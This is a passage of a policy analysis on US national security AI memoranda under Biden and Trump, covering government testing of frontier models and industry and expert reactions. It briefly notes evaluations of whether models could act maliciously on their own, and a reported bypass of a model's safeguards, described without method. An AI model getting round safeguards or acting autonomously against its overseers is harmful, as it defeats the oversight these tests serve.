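### What Trump kept and what he dropped

Trump signed NSPM-11 the following month. The White House blamed bureaucracy for slow adoption, called the Biden memorandum "outdated", and accused it of imposing "ideological mandates" and encouraging dependence on single vendors. It did not say which provisions it meant. The Framework directed Chief AI Officers to promote "equity and inclusion" in AI governance, which may be one of the mandates the White House was referring to, but nothing in the Framework favoured a single vendor.

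The new memorandum has four pillars: adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. Under the accountability pillar, the White House requires AI use to respect civil liberties, the Constitution and privacy law, and makes commanders, directors and agency heads responsible for this "at every level of command". The memorandum keeps two principles from the Biden policy, that agencies must use AI lawfully and that people remain accountable for the results, but drops the detailed rules.

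| | NSM-25 and the Framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden purposes | Nine, most of them narrowly defined | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance |
| Safeguards | Minimum practices for high-impact uses | General duty to test systems, with standard methods due within 120 days |
| Responsible officials | Chief AI Officers, governance boards and oversight officials | Commanders, directors and agency heads |
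| Waivers | Of minimum practices, for up to a year | Of the duty to end certain contracts, for up to a year |
| Reports to the public | Waiver totals, added categories and oversight reports | None specified |

The Framework banned using AI to "unlawfully" suppress free speech. NSPM-11 is broader and bans any use of AI to censor speech, but it does not define censorship. Its ban on surveillance is weaker because it covers only surveillance that is already unlawful or unauthorised. The public text does not mention emotion recognition, immigration decisions or nuclear weapons, though a classified annex due within 90 days may cover some of these.

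Trump also limited AI companies' power to restrict what agencies do. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially alter a system they depend on without government approval, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, as far as the law permits. Nguyen and Horowitz describe the background, a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes," but the company refused to drop contract terms that barred its use in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

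Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks this dispute left open whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful. The question matters more under NSPM-11 than under the Framework, because so much of the new policy is an instruction to obey the law.

### How observers judged the replacement

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights while giving agencies little guidance on how to protect them. EPIC regretted the loss of the list of prohibited uses, the high-impact category and the minimum practices. It also objected that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although noncitizens in the United States also have constitutional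 rights. The wording could not take those rights away, but an agency might read it as a sign that noncitizens' privacy deserved less attention.

Horowitz, who had praised the Biden policy in 2024, saw "more continuity than change" in the new one. Experts from both parties had long wanted humans to remain accountable for military AI, and he thought updating the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons made sense. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, was also favourable. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a decisive shift in priority from governance to speed.

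Horowitz is right about the broad aims, since Biden had also wanted faster adoption and human accountability. But the critics of 2024 were mostly concerned with procedures, and EPIC's argument is stronger on those. An agency head can be accountable in principle even if no one has written down how a system might fail or tested it for bias. Horowitz himself doubted whether people would trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI, because accountability, he wrote, only works if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances.

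The administration may still restore some of the procedures. NSPM-11 gave the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, and the OMB director until 3 September 2026 to issue a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements. They were to match the rules for ordinary agencies, such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". Those rules still require impact assessments, testing and a way to appeal for high-impact AI, so a policy that followed them closely could give the public more than the Framework did. The policy does not seem to have been published by early December 2026, but the officials may have issued it privately, because the White House did not say that they had to publish it.

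Nguyen and Horowitz both wanted Congress to act. Nguyen wanted lawmakers to put the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, the accountability rules and money for independent evaluation in the coming defence and intelligence bills. A statute would survive a change of president, as Deeks's proposal would have done, but it would not guarantee enforcement. Congress had established both the PCLOB and the DHS civil rights office by law, yet the administration left the board without a quorum and planned to run the office with about a seventh of its former staff.

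## Frontier risk, faster adoption and rivalry with China

Civil-liberties groups worried mostly about how government agencies would use AI. AI safety organisations and technology analysts paid more attention to the misuse of frontier models, such as for launching a cyberattack or making a biological weapon, and to whether the United States would adopt AI faster than China. Biden addressed the dangers of frontier models in section 3.3 of the memorandum, which set up a programme of government tests that were voluntary for developers.

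### The tests in section 3.3

The AI Safety Institute (AISI), the main government contact for developers, had to build a lasting capability to test models before release, using unclassified information. Biden also told it to seek tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days.

AISI was to test whether a model could aid cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the building and release of other models with such abilities. Weapons tests mostly measure how much a model would help someone who already means harm, while autonomy tests measure what it could do with little human direction.

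Other agencies were to run tests that required classified information:

| Risk | Responsible agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological, chemical, autonomy | AISI | Unclassified tests of at least two models | 22 April 2025 |
| Offensive cyber operations | National Security Agency (NSA) | A capability for rapid classified tests | 21 February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | A capability for rapid tests, then a first evaluation of a frontier model | 21 February and 22 April 2025 |
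| Chemical and biological, with classified information | Energy Department, DHS and AISI | A plan for future tests, then an Energy Department pilot project | 22 May and 21 July 2025 |

The Energy Department had to test models as the developer supplied them and, where appropriate, after further training that might make them more dangerous.

AISI could recommend changes to a model but could not delay its release. It had to send its findings to the developer and the national security adviser, and a yearly report to the President, but it did not have to publish them.

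AISI also had no role in judging AI that the government wanted to use for national security. Under the Framework, that was up to the agency considering the system. A model could therefore do well in AISI's tests and still be a poor choice for screening people for a watchlist, and only the agency that wanted to use it would have had to check.

### The case for a permanent tester

Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, liked that the memorandum gave the AI Safety Institute (AISI) a lasting role. Many tasks in Biden's 2023 executive order had been one-time reports and initiatives, he wrote in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), whereas AISI now had to build an "enduring capability". Withers expected developers to train models with at least 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4 by 2030. If they did, a single round of tests would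 soon be out of date.

Withers also supported the classified tests. Governments hold specialised data that can make a model much more capable in fields such as nuclear weapons, so unclassified tests of one might underestimate what a hostile state could do with the model. But he warned that other countries could mistake such tests for weapons research.

In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024), an unnamed official told reporters that the memorandum served as a "formal charter" for AISI. Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, was less sure that it gave AISI much protection. In the podcast *Aram Gavoor on the Biden Administration's AI National Security Memo* (Frazier, Gavoor and Patja, 2024), he asked whether AISI was a regulator without a statute, at a time when courts were increasingly sceptical of agency power.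 That legal worry seems misplaced, since AISI could not order companies to do anything. But Gavoor was right that, without a statute, new presidents could close it on their first day in office.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counted eight tasks due within a year for which AISI was fully or partly responsible. In CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he wrote that AISI lacked the funding and staff for them. Biden could not give it a larger budget without Congress. Shea-Blymyer also found the division of work between AISI and expert agencies such as the NSA unclear, and feared that companies would complain to AISI when another agency stopped using their products. Biden had partly addressed these concerns by naming a lead agency for nuclear tests and leaving purchasing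 decisions to the agencies buying the products.

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include Google, IBM and Meta, thought the deadline for the two tests was realistic. Its senior vice president, John Miller, noted that AISI was already working with developers. But AISI's guidance on how to test models was due within the same 180 days, and Miller told Roll Call, in *Biden's AI national security memo calls for heavy lift*, that it was reasonable to ask how the two timelines would fit together. AISI might have had to finish its first tests before telling developers how to run their own.

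### What companies could refuse

The tests were "subject to private sector cooperation", and the memorandum contained no penalty for a developer that refused. Biden's target was also modest, since testing one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI would have met it. Both companies had already agreed in August 2024 to give AISI access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024).

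Writing in Just Security, Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, saw the voluntary tests as a sign that the government relied on "a handful of companies" for any advantage it had in AI. He argued that it was a coordinator and customer rather than the one in control. Sullivan, the national security adviser, conceded part of this when he presented the memorandum, saying that private companies were leading the development of AI. Relying on these companies also gave the government a reason to stay on good terms with them while it was testing their models.

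On the press call, a reporter asked whether the administration wanted to make companies' safety commitments binding. An official replied that the administration was working with Congress on various proposals, but that the memorandum was about the government's own commitments. In the *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), Hamza Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, praised the decision to empower AISI and called the memorandum "a critical step". But he considered it "vital" that the government replace voluntary commitments with compulsory requirements. A president could not have done this fully by memorandum, because a general duty to submit models for testing would probably have needed a statute.

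### How safety organisations and developers responded

Other responses from AI safety organisations seem to have been few and mostly descriptive. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #43* (2024), which also appeared on the forum LessWrong, summarised the memorandum without taking a position. It listed the tests of two frontier models among what AISI "must" do, but did not mention that the tests depended on companies' cooperation. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that works on AI and nuclear risk, was more openly supportive. IST (2024) welcomed the evaluations and the plans to protect developers from foreign spies, and called for more research on autonomous AI agents.

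OpenAI (2024) called the memorandum "an important step forward" on the day it appeared. It agreed with Biden on the need for more chips, electricity and data centres, and thought the Framework could let it do more national security work consistent with its mission, such as translation and logistics. It did not mention AISI or the testing of its models, although it had signed an agreement on such testing two months earlier.

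Anthropic does not seem to have published a similar statement on the memorandum, but it was already taking part in the kind of testing Biden wanted. In November 2024 it disclosed that Energy Department specialists had been testing its models since April to see whether they would reveal dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. It did not disclose the findings but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

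Both companies were also seeking government customers. A week before the nuclear announcement, Anthropic had begun a partnership to offer its model Claude to intelligence agencies, and OpenAI had contracts with the Treasury and NASA. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence of how a developer with less to gain from the government would have behaved.

### What became of the tests

The Trump administration kept AISI but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In written answers to a House committee, Anthropic (2025) said its testing agreement was still useful and urged CAISI to set standards for testing national security risks.

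In a March submission to the government, Anthropic (2025) reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become worryingly better at supporting parts of biological weapons development. The company had found this in its own tests around the time of the handover and confirmed it in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes. The institutes could therefore check a developer's finding on one of the risks Biden had listed, but the company still decided how to respond.

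In June 2026, Trump rescinded the memorandum, including section 3.3, and issued an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. The Brennan Center analysed the order in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). One reason for the order was Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5, a model that could find security flaws in software. Such a model can help hospitals and banks repair their systems or criminals break into them.

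Under the order, developers may submit models for classified testing for up to 30 days before a wider release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it because he feared it would hold back innovation. The Brennan Center doubted that 30 days would be enough for officials and developers to agree on the flaws and fix them. Testing is still voluntary, so a company can apparently release a model over the government's objections, although it might suffer for doing so.

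Trump assigned the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had lost a third of its staff, to set up the tests. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consultative role in designing them. This bears out what Kevin Frazier, the host of Gavoor's podcast interview, said in 2024, when he expected other agencies with their own ties to developers to resist making AISI the main contact. Biden had also assigned classified cyber tests to the NSA, so the change is smaller than it looks.

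The government soon showed that it had stronger tools than voluntary tests. In mid-June 2026, before the new process could start, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Another company had apparently warned officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Hendrix had underestimated the government's power over developers, at least once a model was available. But an emergency restriction is a poor substitute for the compulsory requirements the Future of Life Institute wanted, because the company cannot know the standard in advance and the public may already be using the model.

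### Whether safeguards speed up adoption

In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) argued that safeguards would help the United States adopt AI faster. He told military and intelligence officers that the country could have the best AI and still lose to rivals who deployed theirs faster. He said that "uncertainty breeds caution", so officials who do not know whether a system is reliable put off using it. He compared this to the early railways, where safety standards allowed trains to run faster.

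As a second reason, CSIS said that government employees may avoid AI because they fear breaking a rule they have never heard of, and that a clear list of what is forbidden would reassure them. Gavoor had noticed apprehension about advanced AI among federal staff and described the memorandum as a "permissioning mechanism".

This is plausible, but none of them named an agency that had adopted AI faster after receiving such rules. The argument is also stronger for clear limits than for testing, which takes time however clear the rules are. Gavoor himself observed that civilian agencies were struggling to balance M-24-10's encouragement to use AI with its extensive testing requirements. Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a libertarian research centre, told GZERO Media (2024) that he found the memorandum fairly comprehensive, but worried that Biden's wider AI policy could slow adoption by businesses.

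Paul Scharre, the executive vice president of CNAS, was more concerned about the Pentagon's existing delays. He wrote that the American lead "doesn't amount to much" if the best American laboratories were only 18 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones but the Pentagon was 5 to 10 years behind the private sector. This comparison leaves out how far the Chinese military lags behind Chinese companies. If that gap is also 5 to 10 years, the United States would keep its advantage. Sam Bresnick of CSET thought China's military might struggle with battlefield decisions because of its centralised culture, although some Chinese experts hope AI will solve that problem.

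Others asked whether agencies could move as fast as Biden wanted. Josh Wallin, a defence specialist at CNAS, compared the task to assembling a plane in flight, because agencies would have to hire experts and get them security clearances while the technology kept changing. He called it "a heavy lift" but a critical one. His colleague Vivek Chilukuri thought the changes would take years of pressure from the top, since agencies often resist reform. CSIS noted that agencies had long struggled to remove obstacles to hiring and procurement.

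Gavoor considered procurement the most underrated part of the memorandum. Biden ordered a working group to recommend faster ways of buying AI for national security, including simpler procedures for companies without experienced contracting teams. Gavoor expected faster buying to have large effects, but warned that it could make entrenchment by a few suppliers harder to prevent. The Trump White House later made a similar complaint. But Biden had asked the working group to keep the market competitive, so the risk came from how agencies might carry out the policy rather than from its stated aims.

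ITI's president, Jason Oxman, praised the memorandum and urged officials to draw on industry's expertise, according to FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. 'squandering' its lead*. ITI's members stood to gain from faster government buying, so its support is weak evidence that the safeguards were adequate.

In 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements to put AI companies' systems on its classified networks, but these don't show whether Sullivan was right. The Framework was still in force while the Trump administration was also pushing agencies to adopt AI, so it is impossible to tell whether the safeguards helped adoption, hindered it or made no difference.

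### Too much attention to frontier models?

Bill Drexel of CNAS thought the memorandum focused too much on frontier models, whose value for defence was uncertain. He wrote in Just Security that many of the most important military uses of AI so far had little to do with frontier models. Bresnick agreed that the models' benefits for military decisions and logistics were largely unproven, and pointed out that the memorandum ignored smaller models that can run on drones.

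His colleague Owen Daniels saw a benefit in the memorandum's approach, which was broader than that of the Pentagon's Replicator initiative. He expected the memorandum to encourage agencies across the national security establishment to look for new uses of AI. Withers thought it would be reckless not to prepare for large advances, even in areas where existing models had disappointed.

Mythos 5 strengthens Withers's argument. By 2026 this frontier model was good enough at finding software flaws to prompt a presidential order, and in 2024 Biden had told the NSA to prepare for that kind of risk. But Drexel's complaint was partly about the balance between frontier models and cheaper systems for drones and other equipment. One frontier model's success in cybersecurity does not show that the government was right to neglect those systems.

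### Competition, cooperation and treaties

Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, approved of how seriously the administration took the danger of losing the AI race. Rosen and the Future of Life Institute thought the race itself could do harm. Rosen objected to Sullivan's aim to "win the competition for the 21st century", arguing that such language would not help bring China into international agreements on AI. Chaudhry warned against "a purely competitive approach" and argued that the United States needed to work with its competitors as well as its allies to make AI safe.

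The policy also made room for diplomacy. Sullivan described a May 2024 meeting in Geneva where American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks, and said the United States should always be willing to talk. Biden told the State Department that its strategy for international norms should include guidance on engaging with competitors. But CSIS found that most of the memorandum set out how to outcompete China, which it never named. The memorandum gave agencies many detailed tasks on chips, talent and counterintelligence, while its section on international governance required only one strategy document. Drexel added that talks with China had not yet led to tangible action.

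Daniels thought the memorandum could still influence other countries as a "costly signal" that the United States would develop military AI responsibly. Such a signal is convincing because sending it insincerely would hurt the sender. He was unsure whether competitors would believe it. They had some reason for doubt, because a president could withdraw the policy with few consequences, as Trump did less than two years later.

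Drexel also thought that the United States talked too much about norms and did too little to help other countries build AI. He wrote that China was offering developing countries skills, infrastructure and working systems, which could eventually give China more influence over the rules as well. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, made a similar point to Roll Call about Chinese investment in Africa.

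The memorandum largely supports this criticism. Biden wanted "equitable access to AI's benefits", but the only task in the international section was the strategy on norms. Plans for joint AI development covered "select allies and partners" and began with a feasibility study. Sullivan did preview a separate policy on spreading AI around the world. Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS warned that American controls on chip exports were already leading some countries to seek AI of their own, so countries promised access might still fear that Washington would cut it off.

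Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international law at Liverpool John Moores University, wanted norms with legal force. Biden had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding commitments supported by more than 50 countries. Chengeta saw it as a useful step but not a substitute for law, and proposed a general convention on military AI, with binding protocols on particular technologies such as autonomous weapons. He also objected that the declaration called for states to "minimize unintended bias", when human rights law requires them to eliminate discrimination whether or not it is intentional.

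The administration showed little interest in a treaty of this kind. When a reporter asked on the press call whether the United States would consider a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, officials pointed to the declaration and the Pentagon's directive. Nearly two years later, in September 2026, ministers and United Nations officials at a forum in New York called on states to begin negotiations that November on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute.
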